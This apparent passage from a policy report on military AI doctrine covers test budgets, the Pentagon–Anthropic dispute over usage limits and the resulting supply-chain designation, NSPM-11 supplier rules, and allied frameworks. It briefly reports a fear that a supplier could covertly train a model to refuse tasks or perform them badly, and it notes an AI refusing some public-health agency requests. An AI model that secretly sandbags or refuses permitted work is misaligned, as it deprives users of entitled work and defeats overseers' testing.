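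It is less clear how many people should specialise. Hegseth announced new military specialties for robotics so that people could make a career of it. As DroneLife describes it, the House bill leans towards making drone skills a routine part of every soldier's training. A force probably needs both specialists and general training. Most soldiers can learn to fly a small drone, but supervising a swarm or noticing that a model has got worse takes repeated postings. Under the usual rotation, officers often leave just as they become good at such work.

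AI can also cause a force to lose skills it already has. A headquarters that replaces hundreds of planners with software loses the people who could train their successors. The doctrine should budget staff time for analysts to practice regularly without the software, so that they can keep working when it fails. If 30 analysts each spend a tenth of their hours practicing, the unit needs only three or four more analysts to get the same amount of work done.

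### Protected money against a free hand

Suppose a programme for a new loitering munition has a budget of $500 million. Its test plan requires 3,000 failure-free trials to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At $20,000 each, the trials cost $60 million, or 12% of the budget. Training 200 operators at $50,000 each adds $10 million, or 2%. All these figures are illustrative.

Suppose the enemy fields a jammer that defeats the munition's radio. A better radio would cost $40 million, and the programme has committed all its money except the $60 million set aside for testing. A commander who is free to spend the test money buys the radio. The remaining $20 million pays for 1,000 trials. Even if the munition never fails in them, the testers can only conclude that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is three times the limit in the plan.

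The commander may still be right to move money from testing to a new radio. A munition that cannot get through the jamming is useless however well the force has tested it, and the next budget could be a year away. But commanders would be tempted to cut testing even without a jammer, because extra munitions are visible at once, while missing trials become visible only if something goes wrong, perhaps under the next commander. The new radio also needs testing, so the transfer shrinks the test budget just as the need for testing grows.

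Protecting funds for testing has precedents. The Senate authorisation bill has one section on minimum capital investment in repair depots and another that forbids cuts to funding for foreign language training. As with testing, neglecting depots and language training saves money now but causes damage years later.

A doctrine should protect the work in the test plan rather than a fixed share of the budget, because a small programme needs as many trials as a large one to show the same failure rate. Testing that costs $60 million would exceed the whole budget of a $50 million programme but take only 1.2% of a $5 billion one. Cheaper methods also change the share needed. If the testers could run 2,700 of the trials in a reliable simulation at $200 each and the other 300 live, the cost would fall to about $6.5 million, and protecting 12% of a $500 million budget would leave more than $53 million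 unused.

The commander also needs a way to respond to the jammer. A clause could allow the transfer and attach a consequence to it:

Each programme must set aside enough money to complete its approved test plan and train its operators. A commander may spend this money on an urgent military need after telling the independent test director in writing what the force will no longer be able to show about the system. Until the programme completes the missing trials, the force may use the system only within limits that the completed trials support. The programme must restore the money within 12 months.

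Those limits might restrict the munition to open country and require an officer to approve each target. The commander gets the radio at once and has a reason to finish the tests, because the restrictions stay until the tests are done. The clause would fail if commanders could declare every shortage urgent, so the department should publish how often they use it and how much of the money they pay back.

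## Securing computing power and AI models

A military with the money and staff for AI can still be unable to get it, because a few companies train the strongest models and own most of the data centres that run them. Vinh Nguyen, the US National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". His essay is one of two in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank.

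A doctrine therefore has to settle three questions about suppliers:

- Who sets limits on how the force may use a model?
- Who can change the model or switch it off?
- What happens if the supplier leaves, or the government dismisses it?

A supplier can gain influence without meaning to. Wei and Shu point out that officers may get used to what one model will and won't do, and come to plan within its limits.

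### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time.

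In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its limits before putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended this demand to every supplier by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans.

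Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the department would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

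The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She also held that the law in that case concerns covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

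The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

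On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but the California ruling blocks the wider boycott.

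### The case for each side

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a company opposed to a particular use could train its next model to refuse it or do it badly, and that the change would be hard to detect. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" this kind of manipulation. At the hearing in May, his colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

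A supplier's veto could also be dangerous in combat, because a crew under attack can't wait for the company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool the force depends on.

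Anthropic's strongest argument is that it had no means of interfering. It cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its contractors test each new model before use. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close here" on a new contract.

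The government did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access, and it stopped arguing that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The remaining risk is a tampered update. Judge Lin relied on the Pentagon's tests, but these could miss a deliberately hidden flaw. The same is true for every supplier's models, so this weakness justifies precautions against all suppliers more clearly than it justifies excluding one. The Pentagon can reply that it has more reason to distrust a supplier that has openly fought it over a military use. That would justify choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. The courts disagree about whether it also justifies the designation.

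Neither court decided whether "any lawful use" is a good rule. One argument for it is that an elected government, unlike a company, answers for military decisions. Another is that commanders would otherwise have to follow different limits for each model. The rule's weakness is that the law places few explicit limits on military AI, and the department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Congress could remove much of the conflict by legislating, as Nguyen recommends. The Senate committee's June framework addressed both subjects on which Anthropic had refused to yield.

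### What other suppliers accepted

In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published.

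In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet, mentions the announcement but doesn't name the companies or give the terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all eight contracts allow any lawful use.

But a contract cannot guarantee that the model will do the work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Testers should therefore check every supplier's model for refusals on the tasks the force needs.

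### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

The White House memorandum of June 2026 answers some of these questions:

- **Control.** Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Several suppliers.** Agencies had until 3 October to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors.
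- **Termination.** As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor.
- **Waivers.** An agency may keep such a company for up to one year where national security requires it, for example for an urgent operation or for testing. The agency's head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

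Claude Gov arguably met most of the control rule already, since Anthropic could not change or disable it after delivery. A model that runs on its supplier's servers would be harder to fit within the rule, because the supplier could cut off access even if it had promised not to. It is less clear whether a purely contractual ban on some uses counts as a capability to "prevent use". A drafter copying the rule should specify whether it does, and should define a material change. A sensible definition would be any change to the model's weights, because such a change should also trigger new tests.

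The termination rule works against the aim of having several suppliers. If a force has three good models and dismisses one company, the remaining two gain bargaining power. The memorandum does not define how many incidents make up a "pattern", so a company cannot tell when a disagreement over terms puts its other contracts at risk. Michael Horowitz, in the other CFR essay, asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

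Commentators disagreed about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Horowitz thought it mostly continued the Biden memorandum it replaced, and worried more about whether the administration would follow its own text. Nguyen thought the control rule settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what it may do.

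The privacy group EPIC made the most specific criticism. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, named others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 has no equivalent framework, and that some of its privacy language refers only to American citizens, although noncitizens in the country also have constitutional rights. NSPM-11 did order officials to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of the lost detail.

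### Making a model replaceable

Wei and Shu propose that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They recommend that the state own the software around the model, including the approval rules, the logs and the choice of model for each task. Their paper contains no cost figures, so the ones here are illustrative.

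Models should share a standard interface, so that each returns its results in the same format. For a proposed target, the results might include the location, the type of object, the confidence score, and the date and source of each image. The force pays for the engineering and may lose features that only one model offers. A common format does not make confidence scores comparable between models. Suppose that at a confidence score of 0.8, 80% of the old model's recommendations are right but only 60% of the new model's are. If staff keep the old threshold, the error rate at that score doubles from 20% to 40%. Staff therefore have to reset the threshold for each model.

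If the force holds a complete copy of the model on its own computers, the supplier cannot withdraw it overnight. The force needs hardware to run the model, security to stop an enemy stealing it, and a licence that lasts beyond the contract, for which suppliers will probably charge heavily. The copy also becomes outdated, because improving a model like Claude requires engineers to replace it with a newly trained one. A held copy protects only against withdrawal by the supplier, so it would not have helped units that wanted to keep Claude after their own department ordered its removal.

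When a force replaces a model, it has to repeat the testing for each task. Five tasks at 3,000 trials each make 15,000 trials, which take 30 days at 500 a day. Operators also have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong.

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude gives a sense of the time available. A switch might take these times, assuming that each step waits for the one before:

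| Step | No preparation | Second contract and standard interface ready | Second model also tested, with trained operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract | 60 days | 0 | 0 |
| Connect the model | 45 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Test it | 60 days | 60 days | 10 days |
| Legal review and training | 45 days | 45 days | 10 days |
| Total | 210 days | 115 days | 30 days |

The unprepared force misses the deadline by a month, while the best-prepared one has to keep paying a second supplier and retesting that supplier's model after every update. If this backup costs $5 million a year and would prevent damage the force values at $50 million if the main supplier left, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of losing that supplier is above 10%. Most planners could not estimate that chance well, but they can limit the spending to tasks where a long gap would do the most harm. The second model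 is less useful as a backup if it runs in the same company's data centre as the first.

A contract clause could cover all three questions about suppliers:

> The supplier must list every limit on use in the contract and disclose any task that it has trained the model to refuse. It must deliver a complete copy of each approved version and must not change that copy. If the contract ends for any reason, the force may use the last approved version for 12 months within the same limits. During the first 90 days, the supplier must help the force move to a replacement.

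The first sentence would let a supplier negotiate limits, and let the force reject them, before the force depends on the model. A supplier could still hide a refusal, but doing so would clearly breach the contract.

### The computing roadmap and test range

Held copies and second models also need processors. NSPM-11 required White House science and budget officials to work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to produce a computing roadmap by 3 September 2026. The White House wanted all national security agencies to have adequate access to advanced computing, and asked that the roadmap include high-security data centres and an AI test range.

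The memorandum does not require the roadmap to be published, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials met the deadline. It also makes the test range subject to funding from Congress. Stopgap spending laws usually prevent the Pentagon from starting new programmes, so a range without earlier funding would probably have to wait for a full-year spending bill.

A shared test range could make it easier to switch suppliers. Testers could run several suppliers' models on the same secret scenarios every month and keep the results. If a force lost one supplier, it would already know which of the others did best at tasks such as telling rocket launchers from crane lorries. The range would need its own processors, because units in combat will want any that it shares with them.

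### Dividing too few processors

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 processors and its users want 1,400. Missile warning needs 300, targeting 500, logistics 400 and testing 200. The table compares three ways to divide the available processors.

| Use | Demand | Strict priority | Priority with a floor of 100 for testing | Equal percentage cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 300 | 300 | 300 | 214 |
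| Targeting | 500 | 500 | 500 | 357 |
| Logistics | 400 | 200 | 100 | 286 |
| Testing | 200 | 0 | 100 | 143 |

Equal cuts leave missile warning short by 86 processors, and people could die within minutes as a result. Strict priority protects warning and targeting but stops testing, so after a few weeks the force would have to choose between outdated models and untested ones. With the floor, testing continues at half speed, and tests that should take ten days take twenty. However, logistics then gets only a quarter of what it needs, and picking targets quickly helps little if ammunition arrives late.

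The better solution is to check whether targeting needs all 500 of its processors. Suppose they produce 1,000 recommendations a day, but the unit's reviewers can check only about 500. If the work scales evenly, 250 processors are enough for targeting, and logistics can get 350 instead of 100 without reducing the minimum reserved for testing. The headquarters should hire more reviewers before it gives targeting more processors.

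Tasks can also share processors by using them at different times. If warning needs all 300 processors during an attack but only 150 at other times, testing can use the other 150, provided the software can reassign them to warning within seconds of an alert. Logistics forecasts can often run at night.

Before a shortage occurs, the doctrine should set the order of priority for computing power and the minimum number of processors reserved for testing, and name the officer who may change them. In an emergency, that officer might use the testing processors for other work for up to three days. If all 100 were used for that long, testing would lose 300 processor-days, which the headquarters could make up by giving testing an extra 50 processors for six days. Until the lost time is made up, units should keep using the last model version that passed its tests.

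## How United States allies have written their rules

Britain and Australia apply their rules to AI throughout defence, so they cover a program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve as targets. The US Directive 3000.09 excludes most such programs. But neither Britain's nor Australia's published policy specifies what an operator must be able to stop. NATO has agreed broad principles and relies on its members to apply them. France and Japan have written narrower texts, France on lethal weapons and Japan on research and development.

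The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Its Australian counterpart is the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026). NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

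| | United Kingdom | NATO | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that defence develops or buys for its own needs, from target recognition to personnel software, but not low-risk office tools | AI that members develop or consider using for defence | All AI for fighting and for support work, except at the signals intelligence agency, which has its own framework |
| Human control | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Human judgement is "central"; an official chooses the form of control for each system |
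| Override | Limits on behaviour and a considered response to failure; no general right to abort | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Provision for the risk of failure; no specific override rule |
| Review and approval | A risk rating decides who approves, up to ministers | Left to members | Controls in proportion to risk, and legal advice on whether a weapon needs an Article 36 review; no fixed approval levels |
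| Who is accountable | People identified for each context of use | "Clear human responsibility" | An Accountable Officer at each stage of a system's life |

### British risk levels and approvals

Suppose the British Army wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone video and recommends strikes. Under JSP 936, the project team must assess the ethical risk at the outset, and again whenever a material change affects it. The team considers the likelihood and the impact of harm together, and the resulting rating decides who must approve the project:

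| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation responsible, here the Army, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |

The ministry gives special attention to AI that produces "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, but the team refers a weapon to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough. Under the American directive, by contrast, certain types of weapon go to three senior officials whatever their estimated risk.

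The weak point in the British system is that it rates projects by residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose the launcher software makes 50 wrong recommendations a month. If officers catch 95% of them, as the team assumes, two or three get through. If tired officers catch only 60%, 20 get through. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a team could easily overestimate how many errors officers catch, and the Army might then approve alone a project that should have gone to a defence-wide committee. A state that copies the British scale should let a team lower its rating for human review only after measuring how many errors the reviewers catch. The ministry has not published the toolkit its officials use to rate risks, so outsiders cannot see how they handle this.

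Each main UK defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, including the three armed services, the ministry's police force and the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads. Every year, each board must send the second permanent under secretary a statement on whether its organisation is using AI ethically, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

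The ministry calls these officers' role "strategic and facilitative", and they do not test, certify or deploy systems. If the launcher software led to a strike on a bus, the Army's RAISO would answer for whether the Army had proper procedures. Other people would answer for the training data, the approval and the decision to strike, and JSP 936 requires the ministry to identify them in advance for every agreed context of use. If the Army moved the software from open country to a city, it would have to re-examine both the form of human control and the list of responsible people. This is one of the document's most useful rules, because a change of setting can make a system far more dangerous even if its code stays the same.

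Compliance with JSP 936 is still incomplete. Its cover note says it is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. A year later the ministry considered implementation to be at a "formative stage", and every organisation reported a shortage of qualified people in its statement.

Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires staff to label products made with AI, but it excludes common office tools where the risk is low, so this practice may not be a breach. Without central tracking, the ministry would find it hard to tell whether it is. The ministry has committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026. No later public version is known.

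### What "context-appropriate human involvement" means

British policy treats meaningful human control as the goal and context-appropriate human involvement as the way to reach it. The Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it believes compliance depends on how a system performs its task rather than on what the task is. It thinks engineers could make most concepts comply by changing the system or the arrangements around it.

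The 2025 report gives the fullest official explanation of the phrase. It focuses on the human as "the accountable actor" and ties the necessary interventions to each person's legal obligations during development, assurance and use. On this reading, much of the involvement can come long before a weapon fires, when an engineer selects training data or a commander sets the boundary. This is sensible up to a point, but a weapon that picks its own targets might comply if officials judged the earlier involvement to be enough.

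*Killing By Code*, a briefing from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the ministry's wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group was responding partly to contracts the ministry had awarded to 26 companies for software to support the British Army's targeting decisions. The group's director, Chris Cole, argued that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability", according to Computer Weekly.

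The criticism of the phrase is fair but a little harsh on JSP 936, which adds some requirements that an inspector can check. The ministry must state where people are involved in each context of use, and must have measures to constrain a system's behaviour, which may be limits on area, time or function. Where AI advises an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information, though in JSP 936 "should" marks good practice and only "must" is compulsory. The document sets no minimum level of human involvement, so an inspector can confirm that the Army has described its human involvement but has no published standard for rejecting the description as inadequate.

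The phrase will apply to the Digital Targeting Web, a British project to link sensors, commanders and weapons. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the government announced £1 billion for the project and expected the first elements in 2026. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are approaching a base and order a jet to shoot them down. In another, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. POST doesn't say who decides to fire in the second example, but it describes the web as decision support for human operators, so presumably a person would. JSP 936 requires the ministry to record who that person is. A stricter rule would also require them to look at the drone's images.

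### What binds NATO members

NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the override requirement, which says people must be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. This wording is close to the American version and more explicit than anything in the British or Australian text.

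NATO members have made a political commitment to these principles. No treaty requires them to comply, NATO does not approve their national weapons, and it cannot punish a member whose software violates the principles. British and French officers must follow national law, national policy and the orders of the operation. The principles affect them mainly where their government has written them into its own rules. Britain has partly done so, and its defence ministry describes its five ethical principles as "closely aligned" with NATO's.

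Shared procedures and tests may have more influence on allied forces than the principles do. POST notes that British forces use NATO's joint targeting doctrine, so a change to that doctrine could alter what a British officer does at each step of a strike. In its 2024 strategy, NATO called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If NATO admitted only certified models to its shared networks, members would have a strong practical reason to comply. The standard's effect would then depend largely on whether a certificate covered one version of a model or every later update.

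In October 2026 a minister described Britain's part in this more loosely, as working with allies to "advance the Alliance's approach" to responsible use. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentions no binding rule.

### Australia's three requirements

The Australian policy sets three requirements:

1. Lawfulness: every use of AI must comply with Australian and international law.
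2. Values-based principles: an identifiable official must be accountable, and staff must consider the effects on people. The AI must be explainable, reliable and secure, and its design must mitigate unintended bias and harm.
3. Proportionate controls: testing, training, reporting and other safeguards must match the likely and potential consequences.

The rules on accountability are the most developed. An Accountable Officer answers for each AI capability at its current stage, and staff must document every handover, for example from the office that buys a system to the force that uses it. Before a handover, the outgoing officer must record and communicate the system's risks and limitations. An officer who delegates a task remains accountable. These records would help an investigator find out who accepted a known fault.

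The policy gives much less guidance to a commander who has to decide on a strike. Its examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, all of whom are responsible for equipment. The commander is accountable for their own contribution, but the policy does not specify what they must check before accepting a recommendation. The Accountable Officer chooses the "control model", which can range from a human in the loop to machines teamed with other machines, and no rule links any model to a type of strike.

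An article in The Cove endorses the policy but criticises its lack of this standard, which the article would put in Australia's two manuals on targeting and the law of armed conflict. That seems the right place, because the policy also governs maintenance and office software, and detailed rules for approving strikes would fit badly in it. The gap will matter more as Australia adopts the kind of software its defence officials favour. Veñegas, in *From hardware to algorithms*, describes their approach as a pivot toward decision aids that support human judgement. Commanders most need to know how much checking is enough when they use these tools.

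### France and Japan

France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set out the distinction in an opinion of April 2021. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules beyond the framework it was given and act without military command assessing the situation. After assessing the situation, commanders may assign a partly autonomous weapon tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and area, and they remain responsible for the result.

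The French pledge therefore rules out much less than an American reader might expect. A commander might send a munition to attack any enemy radar inside a marked area for the next 30 minutes. Under Directive 3000.09 the weapon is autonomous, because it selects its own targets. Under the French distinction it could count as partly autonomous, because a commander set its task and limits and the weapon cannot change them. Two allies' policies on "fully autonomous weapons" could therefore cover different weapons.

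France also tries to depend less on other countries' AI. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, report that the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral for models and software, supervised by the ministry's defence AI agency. They also warn against relying too much on AI recommendations where standards for audits, testing and oversight are unclear. Using a domestic supplier makes France less likely to lose access because of a foreign decision, but its forces could still rely too much on AI recommendations.

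Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of AI-equipped defence equipment. They set out three steps:

1. **Classification.** Officials sort the equipment into high or low risk, according to how the AI affects the use of force.
2. **Legal and policy review.** Reviewers check whether a high-risk system could comply with the law and whether it leaves room for human involvement. A fully autonomous lethal weapon cannot go ahead.
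3. **Technical review.** Reviewers examine matters such as clear human responsibility, operators' understanding of the system, reliability and safety.

The main advantage is that engineers can still add an abort link or a better display cheaply at this stage. The American senior review, by contrast, does not cover early science and technology work. The drawback is that rules for research and development do not settle how a unit should use the finished equipment, and they may not cover a model that Japan buys complete from an ally.

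### A recommendation from a partner's model

Allies with different rules often fight together. In the ninety-second scenario from The Cove, the partner's model gives its recommendation a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff have spent sixteen hours building a picture of activity around the target, but the Australian commander has met none of them. The commander asks a legal officer whether they are operating to the partner's standard or their own.

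Australian law and rules of engagement govern the commander's approval, whoever built the model. Australia has joined Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, so an American weapons review does not fulfill Australia's own duty under Article 36. If an American aircraft carries out the strike, American rules also bind its crew, so the strike has to satisfy both countries' rules. In coalitions, each country often has an officer, informally called a "red card" holder, who can veto that country's part in a strike.

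The Cove observes that the partner's standard may still prevail in practice because the partner has built it into the tool. A commander cannot apply an Australian rule about recent evidence if the screen does not show the date of an image. The commander in the scenario tries to verify the target by questioning the partner's intelligence staff, but those staff built the case for it.

An independent check could achieve much more because it adds separate evidence. Suppose the score of 0.94 is accurate, so that 94 of every 100 such recommendations are right, and an Australian drone checks each target itself. If the drone confirms 95% of the right targets and 20% of the wrong ones (both invented figures), about 89 right targets and 1.2 wrong ones remain, and the error rate falls from 6% to about 1.3%. If the partner's staff only reread their own file, they will probably confirm nearly everything,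 and the rate will stay close to 6%.

Different rules also govern the record and the override:

| | Which rule governs | Where it can fail | What to agree before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Australian law and rules of engagement; also the partner's if its forces fire | The tool hides what an Australian check needs | The display shows the model version, the sources and the date of each image |
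| Record | Australian policy for the commander's decision; the partner's rules for its model's logs | The partner classifies or deletes the logs | Both sides use one strike number, and the partner keeps its logs for five years and opens them to Australian investigators |
| Override | Australian authority to refuse; the rules of whichever force controls the weapon to abort | The Australian has no link to the weapon, or the partner strikes alone | The strike order names who can call an abort and who must carry it out |

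JSP 936 addresses part of this problem. Before Britain uses foreign AI or related data, the RAISO or a delegate "must satisfy themselves" that it meets British policy, and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. JSP 936 also notes that partners may share either a model or only its output. The Australian policy applies to AI "for use by Defence" and has no separate rule for partners' models. If the partner runs the model and sends only coordinates, a busy headquarters might treat the message as ordinary intelligence and skip the AI controls.

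Britain will soon have to apply its rule more often. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe two agreements that Prime Minister Andy Burnham concluded within a month. The first, in August, lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The second, in September, created an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Cole and Wilkinson also report worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch" and call for mandatory testing. A RAISO who does not test systems has to rely on evidence from others, and an ally may not want to disclose the faults in its best targeting model.

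An Australian doctrine could settle the main points in a clause:

An Australian commander may approve a strike that a partner recommends only if Australian law and rules of engagement allow it. Before approving it, the commander must see the model version, the date of the newest image and confirmation from a source that neither the partner's model nor the partner's analysts used. If any of these is missing, staff must treat the recommendation as a lead to investigate. The strike order must name an officer from each country who can call an abort, and the force controlling the weapon must abort if either officer calls for it.

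The clause will mean missing some targets, because an Australian unit may have no sensor of its own in range and a launcher can drive away while staff look for one. If that launcher is firing on a partner's troops, the doctrine should let a senior commander defend them on the partner's evidence alone, and record the reason. The partner could also strike without Australian help. A refusal keeps Australian forces out of the strike, but it protects the people at the target only if the partner needs those forces or agrees to look again. The agreement should therefore require the partner to read the reason for a refusal before striking alone, since the Australians may have seen something the partner's model missed, such as a school bus.

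The Australian government has the most bargaining power before it commits forces. If the partner refuses to share test results or open its logs, Australia can still let its commanders use the model only for leads, or test it on past cases whose answers Australian analysts know. Both countries should then rehearse a refusal and an abort in an exercise, with the partner's real software and the ninety-second clock running.

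## Rules in China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine, and texts agreed between states

China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine publish far less about military AI than Britain or Australia does. None of the four is known to have issued a public rulebook comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have to rely on diplomatic statements, military journals and battlefield evidence.

| | Published rules | Official statements | Observed practice | How much is known |
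|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No public directive on autonomous weapons | Would ban a narrow class of weapons and keep the rest under human control | Exercises and purchases, but no major war since 1979 | A lot about theory, little about orders |
| Russia | No full text | Existing law is enough, and each state chooses its form of control | Drones that can reportedly pick targets without a link | Little, and much of it comes from Ukraine |
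| Israel | None on AI in targeting | Analysts check every target independently | Heavy use of targeting software in Gaza | A good deal, but the two sides dispute it |
| Ukraine | No public directive on autonomous weapons | More autonomy is a military necessity | Drones that finish an attack alone after an operator picks the target | A lot about equipment, little about orders |

General law still applies to all four. China, Russia and Ukraine have joined Additional Protocol I, so they have a treaty duty to review new weapons under Article 36. Israel, like the United States, has not joined.

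### China

The clearest Chinese text is a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in July 2022. It divides these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
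- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or target
- it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

The definition appears to require all five, so it would ban almost nothing. A loitering munition that hunts for rocket launchers by itself would fall outside the definition if it had an abort link, attacked only launchers, or used a model that did not change during operations. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already be unlawful, because the law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks.

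China also sets strict conditions for weapons outside this narrow ban. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The American directive requires an ability to end an engagement only for operator-supervised weapons, so the Chinese diplomatic position is stricter on this point. However, the Chinese position is a proposal for an international agreement, and no public Chinese order is known to apply it to Chinese units.

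Chinese officers write a great deal about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used in intelligence, planning, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania's 2017 report for CNAS, described Chinese military authors who expected combat to become too fast for humans, so that commanders would have to hand many decisions to machines. This expectation is the best evidence that China might accept less human control than the United States.

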